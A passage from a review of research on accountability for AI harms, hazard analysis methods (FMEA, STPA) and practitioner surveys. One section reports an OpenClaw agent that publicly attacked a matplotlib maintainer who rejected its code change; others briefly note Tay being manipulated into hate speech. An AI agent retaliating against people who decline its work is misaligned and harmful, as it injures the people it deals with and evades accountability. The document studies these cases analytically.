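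The Uber crash followed a similar course. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed, and video showed her looking down shortly before the car hit a woman crossing the road in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian. Running Uber's software also turned off the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

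Operators do not always get the blame. By the time the public learned about the Therac-25 overdoses, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer, and the technicians' only sign of a malfunction had been their patients' pain. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a widely reported accident, before anyone has investigated properly. Developers can also create one in advance. The Finnish developers whom Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed did so by leaving the final responsibility to users.

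An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, adds that the same people prevent most failures by quietly correcting the system's mistakes, while the AI gets the credit for being reliable. Suppose a program is wrong in 5% of cases and the staff catch nine out of ten errors. Outsiders see an error rate of 0.5%. If that figure leads managers to dismiss the staff, the rate will rise to 5%. The managers may call the additional errors an accident, but anyone who had counted the staff's corrections could have predicted them.

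### Blaming the machine, or nobody

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further than the accident argument. They argue that certain combinations of people, AI systems and institutions make accountability impossible for as long as those combinations last, however hard anyone tries. They identified 20 conditions that contribute to this, drawing on 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. An AI engineer told them that in ordinary software you can find the line of code that caused a problem, but AI systems are probabilistic, so it is "difficult to point the finger at someone".

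Nguyen and colleagues call one of the 20 conditions "discursive insulation". It is the use of stories that AI is inevitable, too complex to govern or beyond human control. People who accept such a story will not expect anyone to answer for the harm. Nguyen and colleagues found 27 passages about this in the earlier papers but only four in their interviews. They suggest that practitioners either do not recognise such talk or take it for granted. Practitioners may also seldom talk this way. The interviews were originally for a broader project on accountability, and the counts do not measure how common a practice is, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

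Nguyen and colleagues applied their list of 20 conditions to OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI agent carry out long tasks with little supervision. An OpenClaw agent had submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. The software's licence disclaimed all liability, and its default settings encouraged the agent to think of itself as "becoming someone". The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions present.

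Yet somebody had set this agent running and, by their own account, could have prevented what it did. The operator was hard to find because nobody had to register the agent, and a rule could require that. The researchers themselves say that some of the conditions can be removed more fully than others. A company can end confusion about who is responsible by naming someone. Weakening the profit motive would take new laws or penalties, which the companies that benefit from it will resist. The only problem that nobody can fix is that a machine cannot experience punishment or remorse. Even then, the researchers say, governments can make people liable regardless of fault or restrict where the system may operate.

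Killoran and Park agree that AI cannot be responsible, and note that courts ask who made which decisions and under what obligations. This also answers the AI engineer, because even if the line of code that killed a patient may be impossible to find, investigators can usually find out who decided that the hospital could rely on the program without a second check.

They nevertheless see a use for the public's habit of blaming the machine, because the complaints can help investigators decide where to look. People who complain that they do not know how a system works are pointing to a lack of transparency. If they complain that it overruled them, it may have taken too much authority away from people. If they condemn the outcome, the system has probably crossed a moral line that its makers ignored.

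This proposal comes from an opinion article, and the OpenClaw case is a reason to be cautious about it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of online comments sided with the agent, mostly in discussions that linked to the agent's blog rather than the maintainer's account. If public blame depends so much on which version people read first, it can help start an investigation but is poor evidence of who was at fault.

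### Assigning responsibility by role

Companies can avoid much of this confusion by deciding who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes a model of this kind for AI in safety-critical systems. For the academic's imaginary medical system, the roles might look like this:

| Role | Task before and during use | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Record which patients the data leave out | Gaps that it concealed |
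| Model developer | Test the model and state its known limits | Faults that standard tests would have found |
| Firm that installs the system | Test the model together with the hospital's other software | Faults that arise from the combination |
| Hospital management | Decide where doctors may use the system and monitor the results | Use outside the tested limits |
| Doctor | Compare the advice with the patient's condition | Ignoring clear signs of an error |

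After a death, investigators could go down this list and find one person at fault, or several, or none. If everyone had done their task competently, the academic's conclusion would be justified, and records would support it.

People still disagree about how to divide responsibility. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) starts from the premise that developers and deployers have distinct responsibilities throughout a system's life. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. It keeps the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the system, but recognises that this organisation may not know about a risk, because a supplier kept it secret or didn't know about it, or because it arose only when several suppliers' products were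 combined. According to Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin would give legal responsibility to the companies or their chief executives, but would still expect developers to account for their own choices.

An organisation also has to know who its suppliers are. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 large model developers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations, including chip makers, investors, and suppliers of data or models. They consider such a map a necessary step towards accountability, though it leaves out private deals. Investigators can use it to work out whom to question, but it doesn't show what those people knew.

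A list of roles does little good if the people on it lack the power to carry them out. Nguyen and colleagues call this "nominal responsibility", as with the ethics staff who could ask for a delay but not order one. The list could even create a new moral crumple zone, because the doctor is the easiest person to blame. A doctor given 40 recommendations an hour to check has 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the hospital managers who set that pace should answer for the errors the doctor misses.

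## Since 2021: attempts to foresee failures with safety engineering

Engineers in aviation, medicine and nuclear power use formal methods of hazard analysis to look for possible failures in advance. AI practitioners who heard about two of these methods in 2022 mostly liked them, but thought their companies were a long way from using them.

### Perrow's theory applied to AI

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) argued that many AI systems are complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, and perhaps more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants. Operators often cannot see why a model gave an output. After a failure, they may not know whether to suspect a sensor, the training data or an attacker. They may also not recognise near misses, so they lose the warnings that other industries learn from. In financial markets or on a battlefield, systems can also react to each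 other faster than a person can step in.

Commercial and military pressures make this worse. Developers have goals besides safety, such as meeting a deadline, and may keep quiet about incidents to avoid revealing how their product works. Developers racing rivals may release barely tested systems even if they want to be careful. Like Perrow, Maas warned that added safeguards can cause accidents, partly because people come to trust them too much. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after their crews got used to approving whatever the system proposed.

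Maas told regulators to treat normal accidents in AI as "an inevitability", but made an exception for decisions that take effect slowly. A court needs time to act on a risk score, so its staff have a chance to notice an error. Hiring decisions based on a screening model also take time. But the extra time helps only if someone checks the model's results, including the applicants it ranked low. Recruiters who read only the top fifth of the résumés have weeks to notice a weak candidate ranked too high, but they can't discover that the model ranked a strong candidate near the bottom.

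Maas tentatively suggested loosening the coupling, making models easier to understand, limiting a system's speed or autonomy outside the conditions it was built for, and not running the same model everywhere. Williams and Yampolskiy turned similar ideas into a practical guide. Its users estimate how soon an AI system's output takes effect and how often anybody checks on it, and score from 0 to 5 how well operators can observe the system and how easily they can correct it. They then rate its coupling and complexity and look up the accident risk in a table. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend extra monitoring for a fast system that people can't observe well, and a backup that doesn't use AI for a system they can't switch off.

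The guide's example of a catastrophic rating is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into posting hate speech in 2016. Williams and Yampolskiy concluded that having a person check each tweet would have prevented this. They are surely right, but they scored Tay after it had failed, which is much easier than scoring a product before its release.

### How companies looked for harm in 2022

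In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. Their answers therefore describe the work of people whose job is to find harm, and ordinary developers may do much less of this work.

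Participants did not share a definition of risk. Some looked for harm to users or marginalised groups, others for breaches of their company's published principles, and a few for human rights violations. One product manager said that sociologists start from harm and engineers start from failure. Many found this flexibility useful for new technology, but it also caused misunderstandings and slowed the work.

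They usually began by mapping possible harms. They read about similar products, imagined best and worst cases, and worked through questions their company had written. If they had the money, they also asked people from the affected communities. Engineers then compared results between groups or tried to provoke bad outputs, while some managers examined how product teams had built and evaluated their models. People at four of the six companies described a formal ethics review. But once a product was in use, practitioners had no rigorous way to find social harm and relied on users, journalists or outside auditors to report it. Holstein's interviewees had described much the same situation four years earlier.

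Like the ethics staff Stanford HAI described, the people who found problems often had no power over product teams eager to launch. Some companies let teams skip the reviews, and an ethics analyst said of them, "It's not revenue generating work". Some repairs would have taken months or years. One research manager had a month to build a set of test questions to provoke failures. Several participants worried that the people on their teams were too alike, and too American, to imagine what might go wrong elsewhere.

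Participants were also unsure about things that more time might not have resolved. One research scientist said that with some social risks you don't know "if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". A programme manager, who described teams having to decide for themselves what was fair enough, worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?"

Interviewees in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reported that some organisations avoid examining hazards because knowing about one could make them culpable. The researchers had personal connections to the 37 people they approached, but got only eight interviews. Two of the eight asked to see the questions in advance so that they could get approval. An organisation that avoids examining hazards can truthfully say after an accident that it did not foresee the harm, which is a good reason to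 judge developers by what a competent search would have found instead of by what they knew.

One company that Martelaro and colleagues heard about had tried the opposite incentive, paying employees a bonus if a failure they had warned about later happened. This rewards people for speaking up, but not when colleagues fix the hazard in time. At another workplace, a designer was missing from discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", though designers often know best how people will use a product.

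### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on the space shuttle and on nuclear plants. They divide a system into functions or steps and ask how each one can go wrong. For the model that screens job applicants, a team might proceed like this:

1. List the functions. The software reads the résumé file, the model scores it, and a list shows recruiters the top fifth.
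2. Find the ways each function can fail. The model might score women lower than equally qualified men.
3. Describe the effect and rate its severity from 1 to 10. Qualified women would lose interviews, which the team rates 8.
4. Find the cause and rate how likely it is to occur. Past recruiters may have favoured men, and the team rates this 4.
5. List the existing checks and rate how hard the failure is to detect. The team measures only overall accuracy, which can hide the gap, so it chooses 7.
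6. Multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number: 8 × 4 × 7 = 224, out of a possible 1,000.
7. Choose remedies, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

Rismani and colleagues describe the rating in step 5 as the likelihood of detection, but it has to measure how difficult a failure is to detect. Otherwise, a well-hidden failure would get a low number.

Suppose the team now decides to compare men's and women's results before every release. The failure becomes easy to detect, so the detection rating drops to 2 and the risk priority number falls to 8 × 4 × 2 = 64. The model is still as likely to mark women down as it was before, so this 71% reduction is justified only if a bad result actually stops the release. If the team also replaced the old hiring decisions with better training data, and this reduced the occurrence rating to 2, the number would fall to 32 and fewer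 women would depend on the test to protect them.

Multiplying the ratings can also mislead. A trivial failure with a severity of 2, an occurrence of 4 and a detection difficulty of 8 also scores 64. Small disagreements about a rating can change which failure the team deals with first. If a file converter that drops the second page of long résumés is rated 6 × 7 × 3 = 126, the team will deal with the bias against women first, because it scores 224. But if a colleague rates the occurrence of that bias as 2 instead of 4, its score drops to 112 and the converter comes first.

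### System-theoretic process analysis

Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), is based on her view that accidents come from inadequate control. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and then examine how people and machines control each other. Because they don't estimate probabilities, they don't have to guess whether a social risk is 10% or 90% likely, but they also have no number to help them decide what to fix first.

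For the screening model, the loss might be that a qualified applicant misses a fair chance at a job. The hazard, the dangerous state that comes before the loss, is that the software rejects the applicant before anyone reads the résumé.

The analysts next draw the control structure. Managers decide what share of résumés recruiters will read, the software chooses which ones, and recruiters decide whom to interview. Feedback should travel the other way, and in this case the recruiters' decisions go back to the developers, who use them to retrain the model every three months.

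Then the analysts take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. One such action is passing a résumé to a recruiter:

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The action is missing | The software leaves out a qualified applicant |
| The action itself does harm | The software passes on a résumé without its second page, and the recruiter rejects it |
| The timing is wrong | The résumé arrives after the recruiters have filled every interview |
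| The action stops too soon | The software fills its quota before it has scored the late applications |

Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. For example, the software might leave out a qualified applicant because the developers count every unread résumé as a rejection when they retrain the model. In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 applicants, 500 have had a career break. Recruiters read 2,000 résumés, including 40 from people with a break, and shortlist half of those they read from each group. But the new training data will record that recruiters shortlisted only 20 of the 500 people with a break (4%), compared with 980 of the 9,500 others (10.3%). The next model will learn to associate a break with less than half the chance of being shortlisted. It will rank these applicants lower, so recruiters will read even fewer of their résumés.

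No part of this system has failed. The model ranks people according to patterns in its training data, the recruiters read what their managers told them to read, and the developers retrain the model on schedule. A team using FMEA could check each part against its specification and find nothing wrong, although an alert member might question how the developers label unread résumés. An STPA diagram makes the gap easier to see because it shows that no feedback arrives about the applicants the software left out.

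The developers could treat unread résumés as unknown, and recruiters could read a random sample of them. If they read 200 of the 8,000 and found 20 people worth interviewing, there would probably be about 800 in total. Perrow might object that every new check is another part that can fail. Kroll and colleagues answer, following Leveson, that a control can make a system safer if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep the two consistent. They think it is even better to redesign the system to remove the hazard, which reduces complexity as well as risk. For example, an employer with only 50 applicants could have someone read every résumé.

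### What practitioners thought of the two methods

In each interview, Rismani and colleagues spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. They then discussed each for ten minutes, changing the order between interviews. Participants agreed strongly that the methods would give their work a structure it lacked, and many wanted to use them early in development. They saw different strengths and weaknesses in each:

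| | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| **FMEA** | Clear steps, and close to what some teams already did | Ignores the social setting unless analysts add it; large models are hard to divide into functions; the list of failures may be incomplete |
| **STPA** | Starts with people and what they stand to lose; shows how the model fits into a larger decision | Unfamiliar; needs many teams to cooperate; simplifies social relations into control and feedback; it is hard to say where the system ends |

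Many participants thought the main obstacle was their employers. A product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies would have to hire a new type of person. Martelaro and colleagues interviewed someone who had already tried a new hazard analysis method at a company. The company appreciated the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Others said developers change AI products so often that an analysis is out of date as soon as it is finished.

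These are first impressions from people who had no training in safety engineering and did not try the methods on a real product. Some participants wanted proof that STPA works before they would spend time on it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which proposes the method for the most advanced AI models, cites the best figure available, from a pilot study at Google. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Finding these at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for less than ten months of one person's work. But the estimate relies on hindsight, and the pilot concerned keeping Google's services running, where engineers can usually agree on what counts as a failure.

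### Prompts, impact statements and past cases

Most people who develop new AI techniques use no formal method. For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer science researchers at North American universities, nine of whom worked mainly on AI or a related area. All 20 said researchers should think about the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had experienced some. Yet none looked for such consequences unless a funder, conference or ethics board required it, and four said they spent no time on it.

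Some thought their work was too far from everyday use to hurt anyone, or that good intentions made harm unlikely. Others relied on their university's ethics board. American rules require these boards to protect the people who take part in a study and specifically forbid them to weigh its effects on society. Some doctoral students assumed their supervisors had thought about the consequences, while some professors assumed students had learned to do so in an ethics course.

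One language researcher put a demonstration online and expected few visitors, but the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it misbehave. The researcher spent nights repairing the system and eventually published a disclaimer. The researcher later said it was "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" before people use a system in the real world. The particular inputs may have been hard to predict, but by the time of the interviews Tay had already shown what people may do to a language program they can reach online, and a small trial with invited users would have given some warning.

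The word "unintended" makes such cases harder to judge. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences, meaning unexpected ones. People now usually say "unintended", which also covers effects they expected but did not want. Do and colleagues cite critics who think this term helps people "abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences" of their decisions. The word "accident" can blur the same distinction, since a crash may be unintended even if an engineer predicted it.

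Some conferences have asked authors to write about the possible harms of their work. Researchers told Do and colleagues that these statements were "superficial". Authors often wrote them after finishing the study, when it was too late to change the design, and reviewers rarely gave them much weight. Grant applicants had a reason to describe only benefits. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, replaced its required statement with a checklist that had more guidance. According to Kroll and colleagues, there is little research on whether the documents that developers now write about their data and models make systems safer.

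There is better evidence for prompting people to consider harms while they work. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that shows people news about past AI incidents and AI-generated suggestions of possible harms while they write instructions for a language model. Its makers tested it on 42 people at Google. Each person first spent ten minutes listing harms that an email summariser might cause. They then worked on a program for detecting toxic text, using either Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide. Finally, they listed harms that an article summariser might cause, without help. After using Farsight, people were better at spotting harms on their own.

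It is less clear whether participants spotted the harms that matter most. Seven reviewers, four of whom had worked on the study, rated the likelihood and severity of the 989 harms that participants listed, without knowing which tool each person had used. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If experienced reviewers disagree this much, FMEA teams have reason to be cautious about their own severity and occurrence scores. The study lasted a single session, so it did not test whether participants went on to build safer products.

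Several of the researchers whom Do and colleagues interviewed wanted a collection of past cases to learn from. The AI Incident Database is one such collection. Williams and Yampolskiy examined the 92 incidents it held in 2021 and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. They inferred that most AI incidents happen by accident. "Accident" here means only that nobody intended harm, so it includes negligence.

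Their own guide shows how useful past cases can be. They estimated that somebody who took control of a robot vacuum cleaner could do about $200 of damage. In a footnote they added that, since they wrote this, a similar robot had caught the hair of a woman asleep on her floor, and paramedics had to free her. The news report they cite is from 2015, six years before the guide, so two specialists in AI failures had missed a harm that a search for past robot vacuum accidents might have found.

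### Better performance and safety

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll and colleagues, alludes to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on American carmakers, who blamed crashes on drivers and roads instead of the design of their cars. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that the model will score a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

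Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers often confuse improving a model with making it safe, for example when they train it to behave as they wish, add filters or test it for known faults. They accept that reliable parts are necessary, but a reliable part can still do harm in the system where people use it. More accurate image recognition, for instance, can make oppressive surveillance more effective. MITRE's *AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them* (2020) had already urged developers to judge AI first by its effect on people and then by its accuracy. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) drew seven lessons for AI from the way safety engineers study whole systems.

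An American healthcare model selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Less money is spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated how ill black patients were. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of target had introduced it. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped. Similarly, if the AUC of a screening model trained on past hiring decisions rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the model has become better at reproducing recruiters' decisions, including any prejudice in them.

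The criticism is weaker when the model's mistakes directly harm people. If a program that reads cancer scans misses fewer tumours, patients are safer, provided that doctors don't start checking its results less carefully. A filter that blocks only some dangerous outputs may still prevent injuries. So whether better performance improves safety depends on what the model predicts and what people do with the result, and developers cannot learn either from the AUC.

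Kroll and colleagues also describe how large internet companies limit the pressure to launch by agreeing in advance how much downtime a service may have. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes in 30 days. If a team exceeds the limit, it has to postpone new features, and managers who overrule this face consequences inside the company. An employer could set a similar limit on the gap between groups in a screening model's results. But downtime loses an internet company money and customers, while most rejected applicants never learn why they were rejected. Kroll and colleagues think the pressure to prevent harms like that may have to come from regulators.

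### Diffuse harm and general-purpose systems

Hazard analysis works best when people agree on what counts as a loss and where the system's boundaries lie. That is true of a plane crash but not of many social harms. If ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular good applicant, and they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If they all rely on the same model and she sends them the same résumé, the chance is 30%. Each employer could analyse its own hiring process, find an ordinary error rate, and miss the fact that all ten had rejected her.

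Leveson's method can in principle deal with this, because analysts may include regulators and other companies in the control structure. But no employer has the information to diagram that structure, or much reason to pay for the work. Participants in Rismani's study had similar doubts about analysing harm to the environment, because they could not see how to set the system's boundaries. An ethicist warned that analysts would have to choose "proxies for social phenomena", which would be insufficient.

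Hazard analysis also cannot settle whether a system should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that guesses people's gender. FMEA or STPA might make it slightly safer, but neither would resolve the objection to a machine making that judgement at all. Kroll and colleagues, who favour Leveson's approach, leave open whether it can represent such concerns without losing part of their meaning. They also warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake passing it for being safe.

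General-purpose models are a problem because their makers don't know what people will use them for. Participants asked Rismani and colleagues how either method could work on a large language model, which has no single purpose and no fixed group of users. Testing the model alone is not a sufficient substitute. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out that most evaluations focus on the model and can miss problems between it and the people and institutions around it. They also expect that as assistants do more on their own, misinterpreted instructions can cause more accidents.

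*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* offers a partial answer by starting with the worst losses. A developer who wants to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon can study how that might happen without listing every other use. The company that uses the model for a particular purpose is better placed to analyze ordinary harms. An employer that screens applicants with a language model knows who applies, what recruiters see and which decisions they make. But it depends on the model's maker to say when the model changes, because an update could make the employer's analysis obsolete.

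## 2022 to 2026: surveys and reviews measure how common the beliefs are

Interviews have shown that some practitioners regard bias as built in, or a failure as nobody's fault, but not how many do. Since 2022, researchers have tried to get a wider view by surveying hundreds of practitioners and pooling earlier studies. They have learned a good deal about which ethical principles practitioners have heard of and what stops them from acting on those principles, but much less about how common the three beliefs are, because hardly anyone has asked practitioners about them.

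### How Pant and colleagues pooled 38 studies

Pant and colleagues searched four academic databases for papers published since 2010 that mentioned ethics, morals or fairness together with AI and software developers. The search returned 1,337 papers, or 1,073 without duplicates. Practitioners' opinions often appeared in papers about something else, so they were hard to find from titles and abstracts. The researchers went through 683 papers and found only 13 that reported what practitioners thought. They then checked the papers those 13 cited, and the papers that cited them, and found another 25. At this stage they also accepted student theses, reports and preprints.

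The first author labelled each paper's findings, a colleague checked the labels, and the team grouped them into five categories: awareness, perception, need, challenge and approach. A practitioner's knowledge that a team's own biases can affect its product counts as awareness, while the belief that every product has ethical problems counts as a perception. A request for better testing tools is a need, a budget that does not cover testing is a challenge, and conducting audits is an approach.

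This method works for mapping the range of opinions in a new field. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that they did not aim for completeness and that their sample may be unrepresentative. They also left "data scientist" out of the final search because it returned too many papers, so they may have missed studies of the people who know most about biased data.

### The review compared with its sources

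Pant and colleagues make two claims that bear on the three beliefs. They write that some practitioners think AI systems have "ingrained ethical issues", and that some think AI is so complex that they sometimes cannot minimise ethical issues even when they try their best. They cite seven of the 38 studies for these claims:

| Claim | Study cited | Participants | Support in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
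| Every system has some ethical issues at first | Vakkuri and colleagues | 6 | All six agreed that no system is free of faults |
| AI will always have biases | Addis and Kutar | 6 | One person said so |
| AI will always have biases | Frick and colleagues | 10 | None of the quoted interviewees mentions bias |
| AI will always have biases | Widder and Nafus | 27 | One engineer said there is always a risk of bias |
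| AI is too complex to put right | Orr and Davis | 21 | One person imagined how designers might defend themselves |
| AI is too complex to put right | Holstein and colleagues | 35 | One person remarked that some systems are complex and have many components |
| AI is too complex to put right | The Finnish study of students | 5 teams | The students called their designs concepts and prototypes |

By this count, one person clearly believed that bias is ingrained, six believed that some problems are inevitable, and one offered the accident defence while speaking for an imaginary team. These eight people come from three of the 38 studies. The 42 other people in the three studies cited for bias did not necessarily disagree, since the interviewers may never have asked them about it.

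The claim that every system has "some ethical issues initially" goes further than its source. Pant and colleagues attribute it to one participant in the Finnish study and add that developers act to avoid or mitigate these issues. Vakkuri and colleagues report something close to the second point, since most of their interviewees could list steps their companies had taken to avoid or mitigate harm. But none of the interviewees they quote says that every system has ethical issues. The six agreed only that no system is free of faults, and a fault need not be an ethical problem. For example, a program that sorts holiday photographs might mislabel a beach as a desert without harming anyone. One of the six, the head of development at the healthcare firm, even thought AI was not yet advanced enough to need "in-depth ethical consideration".

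The count would be somewhat higher if it included remarks that Pant and colleagues filed under other headings. Christodoulou and Iordanou interviewed an engineer who said that software is "locked into however it was framed" by its developers' social norms. That is a better example of the belief in ingrained bias than the evidence from two of the three studies cited for it. An engineer in the same study said "we don't know the unintended consequences" of a machine's decisions, which resembles the accident defence. In contrast, some of the 51 people whom Rothenberger and colleagues surveyed thought developers must avoid unfairness completely, not just reduce it, so they presumably believed that this was possible.

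Later papers can also exaggerate how many people held a view. Pant and colleagues quote one participant who was unsure who should answer for ethical failures, and mention a few others who wanted to discuss their responsibilities. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, which cites the review, describes these participants as "many AI practitioners". Finding out how widespread a belief is therefore requires going back to the original interviews and counting the speakers. The review is good evidence that practitioners have voiced the three beliefs, but very weak evidence that the beliefs are common.

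Pant and colleagues also suggest that some practitioners avoid ethical questions because they see AI as complex. They cite Orr and Davis for this, but everyone in that study considered ethics a critical part of their work, including the academic who set out the accident defence. The suggestion may still be right, but researchers would have to measure both the belief and the precautions in the same people to test it.

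### Practitioners and lawyers in 20 countries

Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 practitioners and "lawmakers" between September 2021 and April 2022. They use "lawmakers" loosely, since the largest group of respondents, 29%, were law practitioners. The questionnaire, available in English and Chinese, asked how far people agreed with a list of ethical principles and a list of challenges, both taken from an earlier literature review, and how badly each challenge affected each principle.

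| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Transparency is an important principle | 77.8% |
| Accountability is an important principle | 71.7% |
| Privacy is an important principle | 69.7% |
| Lack of ethical knowledge is a challenge | 81.8% |
| Lack of legal frameworks is a challenge | 69.7% |
| Lack of monitoring bodies is a challenge | 68.7% |
| The respondent's organisation considers ethics in its AI work or develops policies for it | 77% |

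With 99 respondents, one percentage point is about one person, so only one more person cited the lack of legal frameworks than the lack of monitoring bodies. About 76 people said their organisation considered ethics or had policies, and 81 said lack of ethical knowledge was a challenge, so at least 58 must have given both answers. Most respondents therefore said their organisation paid some attention to ethics but still thought people in the field did not know enough about it.

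The list of challenges did not include bias, but respondents added it in their own words. One wrote that biases in a system's design "might bring distress" to a group of people. Another wrote that implicit biases "could impact system transparency". Neither wrote that these effects were inevitable.

The practitioners and the lawmakers gave broadly similar answers, but Khan and colleagues found significant differences on a few items, including fairness and the lack of monitoring bodies. The survey was too small to detect modest differences. If the 29 law practitioners were the whole legal group, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 20 percentage points between them and the other 70 people.

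### Development teams in 43 countries

*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* reports on a survey of 414 people in August and September 2024. The respondents included managers, analysts, developers, testers, researchers, ethicists, and security and privacy specialists. Some came through Prolific and others through websites such as Reddit, LinkedIn and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

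The researchers could select people on Prolific by industry but not by job, so they looked for people in software-related industries who knew a common programming language and used AI tools at least once a week. Some participants were not directly involved in developing AI. The researchers recruited 450 people through Prolific and excluded the 120 who did not finish the survey. If people with little interest in ethics were more likely to give up, the results would make the industry look more concerned than it is.

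The survey covered participants' backgrounds, views of AI, use of AI, and knowledge of ethical principles, government initiatives and ways to reduce risk. Participants mostly associated AI with automating work and improving performance. Those who had not yet adopted AI in their development work were especially worried about data protection and security.

When the researchers asked about reducing risk, the answers varied by job. Product managers wrote guidelines, arranged training and often led risk assessments with requirements analysts, who work out what a system has to do. Developers checked the model's outputs and added more varied training data. Testers looked for problems that affected vulnerable users. Security and privacy staff mostly kept to encryption and access control. This division of labour can work well, but only if people in different jobs share what they find. If a tester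 finds that a screening model misreads foreign qualifications and the developer never hears about it, they will not look for better data.

### What the surveys leave out

Neither survey was designed to find out whether practitioners think ethical problems are inevitable. Khan and colleagues asked which principles matter and what makes them hard to follow. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* has four research questions, which cover people's views and practices, their familiarity with principles, the differences between groups, and how people perceive and reduce risk. Two people can both rate fairness as very important and know every government guideline, yet one may think that all AI is biased while the other thinks careful teams can prevent bias.

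Holstein's survey of product teams is still the closest to a direct measurement, but it also did not ask whether anyone could have prevented the problems.

A better survey would specify what it means by "inevitable". Researchers could ask developers to recall the last ethical problem in a product, then ask whether their team could have prevented it with three more months and whether any team could have prevented it with the methods available today. Suppose 60 out of 100 developers call their problem inevitable when the question is vague, but 45 of those 60 say their team could have prevented it with three more months. Most of the apparent belief in inevitability would then be a complaint about deadlines. Only the developers who answer no to both questions think the problem was beyond current methods.

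### What 161 studies of industry found

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The field had grown from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024. The reviewers read all the papers without help from generative AI. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research. All nine had written studies that met the review's criteria for inclusion, so they knew the subject well but were partly judging their own work.

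They found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI and why it matters. This work had become more routine and professional, and more companies were using guidelines, documentation and software for detecting problems. Some practitioners had also begun to consult outsiders such as users, experts in the field where the product would be used, and the people who label training data.

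The same practitioners often lacked the expertise, training and support to do this work well. Many of the tools did not suit their products or the way their teams worked. For example, a general fairness tool might compare error rates between men and women but be little help to a team whose chatbot gives worse advice in some dialects. Practitioners also often had difficulty consulting outsiders.

Some of the growth in awareness may come from a change in whom researchers interview. As companies create teams for responsible AI, researchers can invite more specialists, who know more about the subject than the average developer. To measure a change among ordinary developers, researchers would have to ask similar samples of them the same questions several years apart.

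The review also leaves out large parts of the industry. About 81% of the studies (130) included participants from the United States and 39% (62) from Britain or the rest of Europe, but fewer than 6% (9) included anyone from Asia, although Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent are all Chinese companies. Khan and colleagues had their questionnaire translated because they expected the language barrier to keep Chinese practitioners from taking part. The review also excluded studies that covered only public-sector developers or academics, so it doesn't cover people like the tax and police modellers Veale and colleagues interviewed.

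Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, which averaged 27 participants each. The 28 studies that used surveys averaged 201 participants, but their sizes varied widely (standard deviation 354). A few surveys of up to about 1,000 people raised the average, and many of the others must have been much smaller.

### Why awareness does not lead to action

A developer can know that fairness matters without knowing how to build a fair system. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) breaks the task into four skills: noticing a problem, working out which ethical requirement it concerns, choosing a practical remedy, and dealing with any conflict between that remedy and other requirements.

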